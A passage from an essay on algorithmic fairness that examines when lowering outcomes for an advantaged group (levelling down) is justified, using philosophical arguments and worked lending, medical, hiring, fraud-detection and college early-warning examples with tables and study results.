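The case about malignant diagnoses doesn't count against every kind of group fairness. Like Hardt and colleagues' complaint that demographic parity can rule out a perfect lender, it doesn't apply to equal opportunity, which a system that makes no mistakes would satisfy. The accuracy case is harder to avoid, because the same argument works for recall, which equal opportunity requires to be equal across groups. A defender of parity could still reply that parity might matter only when an institution can improve results for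 the worse-served group, just as a promise normally gives a reason to act but may give none once keeping it has become pointless. Thomsen's cases show that parity doesn't always matter, but concluding that it never matters in itself requires assuming that a morally relevant feature counts in every case.

He also argues that Temkin's kind of egalitarianism can't justify parity. Egalitarians care about how people's whole lives compare, whereas parity measures compare decisions or errors. Suppose a system is more accurate for a poor minority than for a rich majority. Lowering its accuracy for the minority would close the gap but make whole lives more unequal. A parity measure would score this change the same as closing an equal gap by lowering accuracy for the rich majority, so even a committed egalitarian has reason to distrust it.

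Thomsen proposes replacing parity with the principle that unequal results are morally bad when, and because, they cause harm. To apply this principle, a developer has to ask how each decision affects the person who receives it. In diagnosis, false positives and false negatives both hurt the patient. In a parole system, where a positive prediction means "likely to reoffend", every positive prediction hurts the prisoner, including the correct ones. The developer also has to ask what alternatives were possible. If better training would raise accuracy for the minority without making anyone worse off, the current system harms the minority. If nothing could raise it, the errors are still bad for the people who suffer them, but choosing this system over another didn't cause those errors.

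A university that uses a system to rank applicants for 100 places seems to pose a problem for the account. Changing the system changes who misses out but not how many people do, so the account might seem to imply that it makes no difference if most of them come from a minority. Thomsen answers that the same refusal often does more damage to someone who is already poor or marginalised, and that a visible pattern of refusals can spread stigma and distrust through a whole group.

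That answer leaves some room for lowering the advantaged group. Thomsen thinks developers have reason to promote equality as long as the reduction in stigma and similar harms outweighs the harm from lost accuracy. A developer who relies on this argument has to show that the benefit is real, which a narrower gap alone does not prove.

### Objecting to how a gap arose

Parity can also be defended on deontic egalitarian grounds. Deontic egalitarians, whom Parfit contrasts with telic egalitarians, object to an inequality because of how it came about. They think injustice always involves wrongdoing, so an inequality that nobody could have prevented is not unjust. A defender of parity who takes this view can treat equal error rates as something an institution owes to the groups it classifies, without claiming that the world becomes better in one respect when a hospital misdiagnoses more majority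 patients.

This fits many complaints about algorithms better than the telic view does. People object to a hospital's recall gap when it results from the hospital's own choices, such as which training data it used. They would probably object less if the gap came from biological differences between the two groups' tumours and the hospital had done everything it could.

The view may not support lowering anyone. Parfit describes one version in which people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down. A lender that accepts this version has a reason to approve more people in B, but not to refuse people in A.

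A stricter version would require equal treatment even when it helps nobody. This version avoids the objection to telic egalitarianism, which is about whether an outcome is better. It still faces Thomsen's objection, which is about whether anyone has a reason to act. Its defenders would have to explain why a hospital that can't raise accuracy for minority patients owes it to them to misdiagnose others.

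The deontic view also makes the parity gap a poor guide by itself, since two equal gaps can have different causes. Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. If we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to correct the result, because favouritism didn't cause it. Someone who thinks people ought to end up with equal shares may disagree. A developer who defends parity as fair procedure therefore needs to find out what caused the gap before deciding whether to correct it.

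### Does the objection reach two-way adjustments?

Most fairness methods raise one group while lowering the other, so their defenders can reply that these methods don't level down in the sense that troubles philosophers. When the lender moves both groups to 48%, 72 people in B gain a loan. Parfit himself is inclined to think a much more drastic exchange would be justified. He imagines that everyone is born as a twin, with one twin always blind, and that doctors transplant one eye from each sighted baby to its sibling so that both can see. His objection to leveling down doesn't apply to this policy.

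In that example the sighted twin's loss is the source of the blind twin's gain. To find out whether the same is true of the lender, split its move into two parts:

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Total | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 360 | 120 | 480 | 30 points |
| Raise B to 48% | 360 | 192 | 552 | 12 points |
| Then lower A to 48% | 288 | 192 | 480 | 0 |

The final result leaves some applicants better off and others worse off than at the starting point. Compared with the middle row, it leaves some applicants worse off and none better off, so the levelling-down objection applies in full if the lender can afford 552 loans. If the lender can afford only 480, the middle row isn't an option, and the groups' interests conflict in a way the objection doesn't settle.

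This argument works only if the lender could choose the middle row, making 192 loans in B while keeping all 360 in A. Without that condition, a clever critic could use the argument against almost any policy by splitting it into a good part and a bad part. The order of the steps makes no difference. If the lender lowered A first and raised B afterwards, the question would still be whether it could have chosen the middle row. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this with their variant of MirrorFair, which spared the advantaged group with almost no loss to the disadvantaged one.

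Lowering A may still serve the lender. In the earlier example with a ten-point gap, the most accurate way to reach parity was to lower B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.44 and raise A's to 0.54. The first of these changes adds 1.44 expected mistakes and leaves a gap of four points. The lender then has three options:

- stop there, which adds no more mistakes
- raise A's threshold to 0.54, which adds 0.96
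- lower B's threshold further, to 0.40, which adds 2.56.

Lowering A therefore causes fewer mistakes than raising B all the way, but nearly one more than stopping before the gap is closed. Lowering A is justified on accuracy grounds only if the gap must be zero. The same is true for profit if 0.50 is the lender's break-even threshold, because everyone it newly refuses in A was worth approving.

Some of the people refused in A would have defaulted, and they may be better off without a loan. But a lender trying to protect people from debts they can't repay would not refuse people in A with a 50–54% chance of repaying just after approving people in B with a 44–50% chance.

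A pluralist egalitarian could still defend lowering A by arguing that closing the last 12 points in the table is worth losing 72 loans. Strict egalitarians would agree, and prioritarians would not. This position is coherent, but it defends levelling down. The 72 people in B who gained loans don't strengthen it, because they would have had their loans anyway.

### What a needless loss expresses

Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Deborah Brake, add that beyond material losses, levelling down can do harm through the message it sends. An institution that withdraws a benefit when it could have extended it may show that it would rather lose the benefit than share it. The people who complained of exclusion get nothing, and they learn how little the institution cared about including them. Brake calls this "unequal concern", which can exist even when everyone ends up with the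 same material result. Removing a benefit can also preserve the old ranking between groups and weaken solidarity between them.

The charge of unequal concern depends partly on motive, and an algorithm has none. A lender that lowers group A's approval rate because of its software's default penalty has shown something closer to indifference than to a preference for keeping group B out, since it accepted 72 pointless refusals to reduce the measured gap. If the lender knew about the alternative and went ahead anyway, the charge is harder to answer, and group A can make it too.

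Resentment is a more practical worry. Thomsen lists it with stigma and lost trust among the likely effects when people learn that an institution treats groups differently. He supports this mainly with research on people who suffer discrimination, which doesn't directly show how applicants react to a fairness penalty. Even so, a white patient at the hospital would have good reason to be angry if she learned that it had stopped flagging cases like hers to make two percentages match. She might well direct that anger at Black patients, who had gained nothing from her missed diagnosis.

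## When lowering the advantaged group may be justified

Parfit's levelling-down objection applies only to losses that help nobody. Four arguments for lowering an advantaged group may avoid this objection, either because the loss helps someone or because the group had no claim to what it loses.

### Goods whose value depends on rank

A master's degree helps its holder get a job, but it helps less when the other applicants have doctorates. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call such things positional goods, meaning goods whose value to a person depends on where that person stands in the distribution. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, sets out their argument for levelling these goods down, which doesn't assume that equality matters in itself:

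1. A benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it.
2. With a positional good, the only way to make the worse-off group's share more valuable is to reduce what the better-off group has.
3. There is therefore a reason to reduce it.

Stopping some people from earning doctorates would improve the job chances of people with master's degrees, even though they would have learned nothing more. Prioritarians can accept the loss to the would-be doctoral students because people who are worse off gain from it. Brighouse and Swift don't think this gain is decisive, because a doctorate also has value that doesn't depend on how its holder ranks against others, and the loss of that value may outweigh the gain.

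The argument can also apply to automated decisions. Suppose a recruitment website uses a model to mark some candidates as "recommended", and employers fill 100 jobs by choosing at random among the marked candidates. The groups have the same sizes and positive rates as the lender's.

| | Marked in A (of 600) | Marked in B (of 400) | Jobs for A | Jobs for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 360 | 120 | 75 | 25 |
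| A falls to 30% | 180 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| B rises to 60% | 360 | 240 | 60 | 40 |

Lowering A gives B 15 more jobs, although nobody new in B gets the mark and the change is therefore pure levelling down when judged by positive rates. Raising B also gives B 15 more jobs, but it spreads B's 40 jobs over 240 marked people instead of 120, so the people in B who already have the mark would do better if the website lowered A. For a purely positional good, the argument therefore supports equal rates but doesn't favour either way of reaching them. Any other value the mark has counts in favour of raising B. Lowering A has a clear advantage only when raising B is impossible or slow, as it is with doctorates.

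Freiman replies that education isn't really positional, because more of it can create more good jobs. In his example, Donna has a doctorate and beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a post at a research institute. Donna then cures cancer, wins new funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary didn't get. Mary still ranks below Donna, but Donna's education has made Mary's more useful. Freiman adds that any good looks positional at a single moment. For example, a rich shopper can outbid a poor one for today's apples, but farmers can grow more later.

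Freiman also cites an estimate that each year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to economic growth. He calculates that losing that much growth would cost a worker who starts on $20,000 nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. He calls his case suggestive rather than conclusive, and it is much stronger against a national cap on education than against a single round of hiring, because the website has the same 100 jobs however many candidates it marks.

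Tyssedal (2025) raises an objection in *What is a positional good?* that applies to a single round. He imagines ten people competing for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the differences in education doesn't change who gets the jobs as long as the order stays the same. Removing the differences forces employers to choose on some other basis, and nobody can know in advance whether the people who used to lose will do better.

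Only the order of the scores matters for an interview shortlist, as in the clinic that follows up its highest-ranked children. Suppose a recruiter has three interview places, and a model scores four applicants in group A at 90, 85, 80 and 75 and three in group B at 70, 65 and 60. Subtracting 5 points from every A score leaves the shortlist unchanged. Subtracting 12 gives B one place, and adding 12 to every B score instead produces the same shortlist.

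The category of positional goods is also very wide. Brighouse and Swift include health, because healthier people can outcompete others for jobs. But it would be absurd for a hospital to miss a tumour to make that competition more equal, which illustrates how easily other considerations can outweigh a positional one.

### Advantages that were never owed

Part of group A's 60% approval rate may come from favouritism. Suppose that for years loan officers excused late payments by customers in A and recorded those loans as repaid on time. A model trained on these records overestimates how likely people in A are to repay on time. The lender retrains it on when customers actually paid, keeps the same threshold for everyone, and now approves 320 people in A instead of 360. B's 120 approvals don't change.

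Correcting the false records lowers A's rate to 53% and the gap to 23 points. The 40 people who lose approval had it only because of those records. Cutting A's rate further, to 30%, would mean refusing another 140 people who meet the same standard as everyone else. The argument from unjust advantage therefore supports lowering A's rate to whatever an accurate standard gives, which needn't be B's rate. If the officers had instead recorded B's punctual payments as late, the argument would support correcting those records, which would raise B's rate and leave A's unchanged.

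Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unjustified, entrenched advantage. If a college admits only people with degrees from all-male schools, dropping that rule takes away an advantage men had no claim to. The same reasoning would not justify barring men from the college.

Some privileges aren't worth extending to other groups. In an example that Mittelstadt and colleagues take from Brake, American colleges with top-level football teams commonly put the players in a hotel before home games because staff expect them to misbehave otherwise. Giving female athletes hotel rooms for the same reason would make little sense, so the better remedy is to expect all athletes to behave.

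A parity gap can't show whether an advantage was owed. A lender would need evidence such as:

- **An independent record of outcomes.** Payments received are harder to distort than an officer's notes. The lender can compare the two separately for each group.
- **Results near the threshold.** If the riskiest people approved in A default more often than the riskiest approved in B, the lender has probably held A to a lower standard. Comparing whole groups can mislead, because one group may simply contain more very safe borrowers.
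- **A blind review.** Staff can reassess a random sample of files without knowing which group each applicant belongs to.
- **The history of the rules.** A requirement that only people in A could meet when the lender introduced it deserves suspicion.

Even good evidence of this kind may apply only to the group as a whole. If the lender knows that about 40 approvals in A were undeserved but not which ones, raising A's threshold to remove 40 approvals will reject the people with the lowest scores. Some of them may never have missed a payment, while higher-scoring applicants in A may keep loans they got because of false records. Correcting the records is fairer than raising the threshold because it removes the advantage from the people who had it.

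People can deserve a benefit even if it results from an unjust history. A hospital might detect 80% of cancers in white patients because researchers spent decades studying mostly white patients. That was unfair to everyone they neglected, but each white patient still has a claim to have her tumour found. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider past injustice an inappropriate justification for reducing fundamental rights, such as voting, or goods, such as cancer recall, that one group can have without depriving another.

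### Gaps that mark status

Relational egalitarians care whether people can live together as equals. They object to gaps that encourage arrogance in some and servility in others, and may want to close such a gap even if the worse-off group gains nothing material.

In *Levelling Down* (2000), Wolff argues that levelling down is right in a few special cases where an inequality has a symbolic meaning. Lotan summarises one of these cases in *Equality Once Again*. A state orders a mayor to segregate her town's only swimming pool by race, and she closes it instead. White residents lose access to the pool and Black residents gain none, but the town no longer treats Black residents as unfit to swim with white residents.

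Closing a pool can also express unequal concern, as when Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public pools and closed all of them instead. Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, argues that the law should judge the withdrawal of a benefit by what it expresses and whether it fits with equal concern for everyone, since the withdrawal can itself preserve a social hierarchy. Nobody could swim in either town, but one important difference is that the mayor had no lawful way to open her pool to everyone, whereas Jackson did.

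The same reasoning could apply to an airport whose face-scanning gates let most white passengers through but often fail for Black passengers, who then wait for a guard in front of everyone. Suppose the airport closes the gates until the supplier fixes them. Black passengers wait as long as before, or longer, but they are no longer singled out as the people the system can't recognise. White passengers wait a few minutes longer. A lender that quietly raises A's threshold has a much weaker case, because hardly anyone would notice the change, so it can do little for anyone's standing.

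Lotan gives the example of Israel's education ministry, which forbids parents of children with special needs to pay for a private classroom assistant because other parents can't afford one. He thinks such a ban is easier to justify in a public setting, within a close group, and when it withholds an improvement instead of taking something away. But he also notes that the ban may deprive the other children of the benefit of an extra adult in the room.

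Withholding an improvement can do as much damage as removing one. If a hospital declines software that would raise recall for white patients from 80% to 90%, it misses ten more cancers per hundred in that group, the same number as a hospital that installs the software and then removes it.

The main weakness of the relational argument is that anyone can claim a group's standing has improved, but the improvement is hard to measure. If Black residents gain standing when the mayor closes the pool, somebody benefits and Parfit's objection doesn't apply. If they don't, white residents have lost their pool and nobody has benefited. Anyone who relies on the argument should at least ask the disadvantaged group whether it wants the change.

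### A temporary loss as pressure for reform

In March 2004 Benton County, Oregon, was about to start issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, as Multnomah County already did. According to The Advocate's *Oregon county postpones issuing gay marriage licenses* (2004), the state's attorney general warned that he was ready to sue. The commissioners responded by refusing to issue licences to any couple until a court ruled on whether same-sex marriage was legal.

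Brake defends the suspension in a passage that Mittelstadt and colleagues quote. She sees it as a tactic to speed up marriage for same-sex couples, and says that gay and lesbian people understood it as breaking down a difference in status. Different-sex couples lost something they had every right to, but only until the court ruled.

Later events give little reason to think the tactic worked. Baptist Press reported that the attorney general was pleased with the suspension and had already agreed to fast-track a court case in Multnomah County, so the suspension probably put little pressure on him. In April a judge found Oregon's marriage laws unconstitutional but ordered Multnomah to stop issuing licences to same-sex couples, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Oregon Judge Puts Hold on More Gay Marriages*. The state's highest court nullified the existing same-sex marriages in 2005, which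 the newspaper covered in *Court Nullifies Oregon's Gay Marriages*.

Oregon had also added a ban on same-sex marriage to its constitution in 2004. Such marriages became legal there only on 19 May 2014, after a federal judge struck down the ban, according to Clackamas County's *Reflecting on ten years of marriage equality in Oregon* (2024). Benton County is therefore a good example of a shared loss that expressed equal concern, but not of one that forced a better remedy.

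Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar tactic for developers. If a model works badly for a disadvantaged group, its developer could deliberately make it worse for the advantaged group too, so that nobody can deploy an accurate version until it works acceptably for both. The advantaged group is often the largest or most powerful set of customers, so a model that fails them is hard to sell. A company that wants to use the model then has a financial reason to pay for improvements.

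Deliberately weakening a diagnostic model for the advantaged group could pressure the buyer to help close the gap, if the buyer knows why the model is worse, what must change before the developer restores it, and that no rival sells a better one. But if a hospital uses the weakened model anyway, patients suffer the missed diagnoses while the hospital may barely notice. Refusing to release the model puts the same pressure on the buyer without giving anyone a deliberately bad diagnosis. Refusal still harms patients if the model would have found cancers that doctors miss, so the developer needs a realistic chance of fixing the model quickly.

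### Why common fairness methods rarely qualify

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that these justifications fit current practice poorly. Most levelling down by fairness methods is unintentional and goes unnoticed, so it can't work as a protest, and developers rarely tie it to a purpose such as removing an old privilege.

The methods are also limited to the existing data. Collecting better records for Black patients or buying another scanner might make lowering the advantaged group unnecessary, but these options are outside the methods' scope. An ordinary classifier also doesn't account for how many loans are available, so it can't be used to determine whether refusing someone in A would free a loan for someone in B.

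That last problem is a reason to change the design, because a developer can often supply the missing number, such as a bank's lending budget or the number of interviews a recruiter can hold. Mittelstadt and colleagues also allow for a broader policy, in which decision-makers lower results for a historically advantaged group across every classifier in a sector. Unlike a default fairness penalty, such a policy would have an explicit purpose, but it would still need evidence that the advantage was unjust and that removing it helps someone.

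### Four questions to ask

Anyone who proposes to lower an advantaged group can be asked four questions:

1. Is the good positional, or is the number of places fixed?
2. Did the advantaged group have a legitimate claim to what it would lose?
3. Does the loss cause a gain for the disadvantaged group that it couldn't get at a lower cost?
4. Is the loss temporary, with a stated condition for ending it?

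The third question matters most. The answer is more likely to be yes for a positional good, because one person's loss can then be another's gain. If the group had no claim to its advantage, its members have less to complain about when they lose it, but taking it away still requires a reason, such as the cost of bad loans. A time limit reduces the harm but doesn't justify it.

| Proposal | Positional or fixed number? | Legitimate claim? | Causes a gain? | Temporary? | Verdict |
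|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 12 points off A's scores for three interview places | Yes | Depends on whether the scores are accurate | Yes, one place for B | No | Justified if A's scores were inflated, otherwise disputed |
| Correct the false repayment records, so A falls to 53% | No | No, for the 40 people affected | Not for B, but it avoids bad loans | No | Justified |
| Cut A to 30% when the lender has money to spare | No | Yes, for most | No | No | Unjustified |
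| Lower cancer recall for white patients | No, in any way that matters here | Yes | No | No | Unjustified |
| Close the airport gates until they work for everyone | No | Only a weak one | Perhaps, in standing and a faster repair | Yes | Defensible if Black passengers support it |
| Suspend all marriage licences | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Disputed |

A developer who doesn't know the answer to the third question can often find it by building a second version that leaves the advantaged group alone, as Chen and colleagues did, and checking whether the disadvantaged group does worse.

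## What raising the disadvantaged group can cost

If the lender raises group B's approval rate from 30% to 60% and leaves group A's unchanged, no applicant loses a loan. But a loan can hurt a borrower who fails to repay it, someone has to cover the losses from defaults, and the lender may not be able to make 120 more loans. In fraud detection and pretrial detention, raising a group's positive rate harms that group.

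### Loans that hurt the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. A borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. Someone who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is zero when p is two-thirds. A loan to anyone less likely than that to repay lowers their score on average.

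The lender has a different break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even when 80% of its loans are repaid.

| Borrower's chance of repaying | Lender expects | Borrower expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | A profit | A higher score |
| 67% to 80% | A loss | A higher score |
| Below 67% | A loss | A lower score |

A lender that cares only about profit stops at an 80% chance of repayment and refuses people in the middle band who would have gained from a loan. Raising B's approval rate helps the group at first, because the next people approved come from that band. Once the lender reaches the bottom band, the lender and the borrower both expect to lose from each further approval. Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change in score against its approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. The curve peaks where the last borrower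 approved has a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls and can drop below zero, which they call active harm.

This can happen with the 1,000 loan applicants. The lender initially approves 120 people in B, of whom 100 repay and 20 default. The group gains 4,500 points, or about 11 per member. Suppose the lender levels up to 240 approvals in B and half of the 120 new borrowers repay. The 60 who repay gain 4,500 points and the 60 who default lose 9,000, which cancels the group's earlier gain. B's recall is now 80%, the same as A's, so the lender has closed the gaps in both positive rates and recall. But B's average score is the same as before anyone borrowed, while A's has risen by 30 points. If only 50 of the 120 new borrowers had repaid, B's average would have fallen by about six points.

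Moving both groups to 48% requires 72 new loans in B instead of 120, so the lender doesn't go as far down B's list. Full levelling up is therefore riskier for B's borrowers, although the lender could also stop at 48% in B without changing A's rate.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and maximising profit with no fairness requirement did not. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it, because a stricter lender sets a lower common approval rate.

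If B is small, its threshold has to fall a long way to balance a slight rise in A's. Liu and colleagues prove that parity causes active harm to a small enough group if lending to that group at the majority's usual rate would lower its average score.

The figures of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The main model also treats a refusal as harmless, but someone refused a loan may turn to a more expensive lender or miss a chance to train for a better job. The lender's scores may also underestimate how likely people in B are to repay. If so, the people it newly approves are safer than their scores indicate, and Liu and colleagues show that such errors widen the range of cases in which a fairness requirement helps. A lender that suspects its records are biased against B therefore has more reason to raise B's approval rate than the main model implies.

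### What later research found

To know where to stop, a lender needs to know how a loan changes people's prospects. The 2018 model assumes that the lender knows this relationship exactly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a training method that doesn't need a formula for it and can use any measurable later outcome, such as a person's savings rate. The method still requires records of what happened to earlier borrowers.

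Valdrighi and colleagues ask when fairer lending pays off for a lender whose past borrowers apply again. They compare an objective that prioritizes the worse-off group and never lowers either group's approval rate with one that shrinks the gap and may lower the advantaged group's rate. Under the first objective, giving fairness little or no weight can be a mistake even for the lender if applicants at the break-even point become, on average, better credit risks after a loan than after a refusal. Approving these applicants costs the lender almost nothing at first, and those who repay return as safer customers.

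For the gap-shrinking objective, the lender's gain on B must also outweigh what it loses by refusing people in A, and B must not overtake A. Levelling up has a practical advantage here because it doesn't turn away customers in A who would have become more valuable. In experiments on the 2003 credit scores, very small weights on fairness did worse than some larger weight under each of the three assumptions about how much repayments and defaults change a score.

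But a gain for the lender doesn't prove that borrowers gained, especially if the lender counts mistakes instead of money. For example, an applicant might have a 50% chance of repaying, which would rise to 60% for her next loan if she repaid this one and fall to 30% if she defaulted. If the lender refuses her now, she stays at 50%, and it can expect 0.5 mistakes when she reapplies, whatever it decides. If it approves her now, it can expect 0.4 mistakes next time if she repays and 0.3 if she defaults, or 0.35 on average. Most of that improvement comes from the case where she defaults, which makes her easier to refuse correctly, while her average chance of repaying falls to 45%.

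### Stricter constraints that help neither group

A tighter fairness constraint may not increase approvals in group B. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the people it accepts and those it rejects. They capped the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary, then examined how each person's outcome changed as they tightened the cap.

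Hu and Chen prove that a stricter fairness constraint can worsen outcomes for both groups. As the constraint tightened, the classifier's training loss sometimes rose without changing anyone's decision. At other points a person crossed the decision boundary. Sometimes that person lost an approval and nobody in either group gained one, so both the training loss and the applicants' outcomes got worse. On the Adult census data, each sex's share of positive predictions rose and fell unpredictably as the constraint tightened.

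They conclude that always preferring the smaller gap violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, a planner should too. This is a strong objection to choosing a model by its parity gap alone, but it doesn't show that every fairness constraint carries the risk. Their cap applies to distances from the boundary, which are only a proxy for decisions, and both groups share that boundary. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if the lender can set a separate threshold for each group, giving more weight to fairness never lowers the disadvantaged group's approval rate before deployment.

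### Who pays for the extra approvals

Of the lender's 480 original loans, 420 are repaid and 60 default. If a default costs 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier credit-score example, the lender's total profit equals the earnings on 144 repaid loans. With 120 more loans in B, half of which default, the lender instead loses as much as 72 repaid loans earn. A large bank might absorb this loss or charge other customers more, but a small one might stop lending.

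Whether anyone should bear that cost depends on whether the loan is likely to help the borrower, which a requirement of equal approval rates does not take into account. When a borrower has a 75% chance of repaying, the lender can expect to lose money but the borrower can expect to gain, so a government could reasonably ask a profitable bank to accept the loss, or offer a subsidy. At 50%, the lender can still expect to lose money, and the loan will probably damage the borrower's credit as well.

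When a hospital raises recall for Black patients in cancer detection, more of those without cancer also undergo scans and biopsies, so some of the harm falls on the group the hospital is trying to help. A court that narrows the gap in detention rates by releasing more Black defendants spares them jail, but some may commit crimes against people who had no say in the decision.

### The refused applicant's complaint

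Levelling up also means holding people to different standards. In the earlier example, the lender could close the ten-point gap by lowering B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.40. It would then refuse an applicant in A with a 47% chance of repaying but lend to an applicant in B with a 42% chance. Since 1% of each group falls in each 0.01-wide score band in the example, 60 people in A would be refused while people in B who are less likely to repay get loans.

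The other ways of closing the gap produce just as many complaints:

| How the ten-point gap closes | Thresholds for A and B | People in A refused at scores that would get a loan in B | Of these, people who would have had a loan before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B rises | 0.50 and 0.40 | 60 | 0 |
| Both groups move | 0.54 and 0.44 | 60 | 24 |
| Only A falls | 0.60 and 0.50 | 60 | 60 |

Unequal standards are therefore no reason to prefer lowering A. Levelling up gives 60 people a grievance about how the lender treats them compared with others. Lowering A causes the same kind of grievance and also denies people loans they would otherwise have received. The lender can't resolve the 60 people's grievance by approving everyone in A above 0.40, because that would reopen the gap.

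The best answer to the complaint is that B's scores are too low. *Reranking individuals* gives an example in which women are as capable as men with the same education but earn less because of bias, so a model trained on past incomes scores them 10% lower. With a single threshold of 0.50, a woman then needs a true score of about 0.56 to pass, while a man needs only 0.50. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 restores equal treatment. This works only if the bias preserves the order of scores among women. If it affects some women more than others, no single adjustment for the group can correct it.

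If the scores are accurate, the complaint is a strong one. The lender can say that the policy serves a purpose, such as widening access to credit in a neighbourhood that banks used to avoid, but it should be able to show that the extra loans serve that purpose. Whether the law permits separate thresholds depends on the country and the kind of decision.

People can make this complaint only if they know about the thresholds. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that warns a college which students may not finish. In *Fairness Theatre*, they point out that two students with identical risk scores can receive different support because of their groups. The adviser sees only the adjusted result, not the choice behind it.

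### When places are limited

If the lender makes exactly 480 loans, it can reach parity only by giving B 72 more and A 72 fewer. A larger budget reduces A's loss. If the lender makes N loans at equal rates, A loses 360 − 0.6N of its original approvals and B gains 0.4N − 120. At 540 loans, A loses 36 and B gains 96. The lender needs a budget of at least 600 loans to level up without taking any from A.

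Many fairness methods change N, the number of people selected, without the user asking. *Reranking individuals* applied seven of them, using default settings for those from IBM's toolkit. In the Adult data, 23.9% of people earn more than $50,000, and an ordinary model predicted this for 24.7%. Six of the seven methods selected fewer people than the ordinary model, and one selected far more.

| Method | Share selected | Gap between men and women | Accuracy |
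|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 26.0 points | 80.6% |
| Learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data to hide group membership | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 76.6% |
| Threshold optimisation, which sets a threshold for each group | 16.7% | 0.5 points | 79.3% |
| Reject option classification, which changes the least certain predictions | 39.3% | 5.5 points | 72.8% |

Learning fair representations is more accurate than reject option classification and leaves a smaller gap between groups, but it selects only one person in 200. If each selection meant a loan, a bank expecting to make 247 loans per 1,000 applicants would make 5 with learning fair representations and 393 with reject option classification.

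Few organisations would accept either total. As *Reranking individuals* notes, quotas and business rules also shape the final decision, so staff usually adjust the threshold afterwards. Suppose levelling up produces 600 approvals, 360 for group A and 240 for group B, but the lender can fund only 480. If the lender cuts both groups to the same approval rate, A gets 288 approvals and B gets 192, as in the two-way adjustment. If it raises both thresholds by the same amount, the gap in approval rates may return. A developer can avoid this by setting the total first and comparing methods at that total.

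Whether a limit on advisers' capacity can be changed depends on who is deciding and how soon. McConvey and colleagues say that flagging 8–25% of students roughly matches what advisers can handle. One method they tested would have flagged about half. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, that means 100 students per adviser in the first weeks of term. Advisers can't raise their limit by September, but a government can pay for more advisers over several years. The public share of Ontario colleges' funding fell from 54% to 32% in a decade.

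A bank that says it has no money for 120 more loans may have run out of capital, or it may just not expect those loans to be profitable. A new loan in B has to displace one in A only if the bank has run out of capital. Anyone who cites a budget to defend lowering A should therefore say who set the budget and what raising it would cost.

### When a positive decision is a burden

In fraud detection, the disadvantaged group is usually the one with the higher positive rate. Suppose a welfare agency flags 10% of 400 people in group B for investigation and 5% of 600 people in group A. Levelling up means lowering B's rate to 5%, which spares 20 people an investigation. A developer who reuses code from a lending system, which raises the lower rate, would instead flag 30 more people in A and leave B's 40 flags in place. Raising A's rate is pure levelling down, because it makes people in A worse off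 and nobody in B better off. If one in ten of the extra flags uncovers fraud, 27 more innocent people face an investigation.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, with devastating financial consequences for people it wrongly accused. Accusing more of the other families would have equalised the accusation rates without helping anyone it had wrongly accused.

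Detention works the same way. In the Broward County data, a single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. A penalty that closed this gap only by raising the lower rate would jail another 22% of white defendants and release no Black defendants.

### Students who disappeared from the list

A flag is sometimes both a burden and an offer of help. Colleges use early-warning systems to identify students who may not complete their programmes, so that an adviser can contact them. A struggling student may need the call, but one who is doing well may find it insulting.

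McConvey and colleagues studied such a system using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't alter the system the college had bought, so they trained a similar model on the college's data and applied six fairness methods to its predictions. In their study, a positive prediction is a prediction that the student will succeed, so the model doesn't flag that student.

Before any correction, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. Among students who did not succeed, it had predicted success for 56.3% of the international students and 43.8% of the domestic ones, so it missed many who needed help.

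Two of the methods required specifying which group was disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smallest group, which for residency was international students. One method, bias mitigation post-processing, changed 706 of the 42,138 test predictions, all for international students and all towards success. Their predicted success rate rose to 95.6%, which widened their lead over domestic students from 16 points to 20. The share of unsuccessful international students whom the model wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. These rates imply that roughly 580 of the 706 changed predictions were for students who did not succeed.

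The correction removed flags from international students, who were already flagged less often than domestic students. This was a mistake whether a flag is mainly a stigma or mainly an offer of help. If it is mainly a stigma, the method gave relief to the group that was already better off. If it is mainly an offer of help, international students were already getting less help, and the method reduced it further.

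The other method, reject option classification, relabelled students whose predicted chance of success was between 40% and 60%. It predicted success for those in the smallest group and failure for the rest. This raised the international rate slightly, to 92.1%, and cut the domestic rate to 71.3%.

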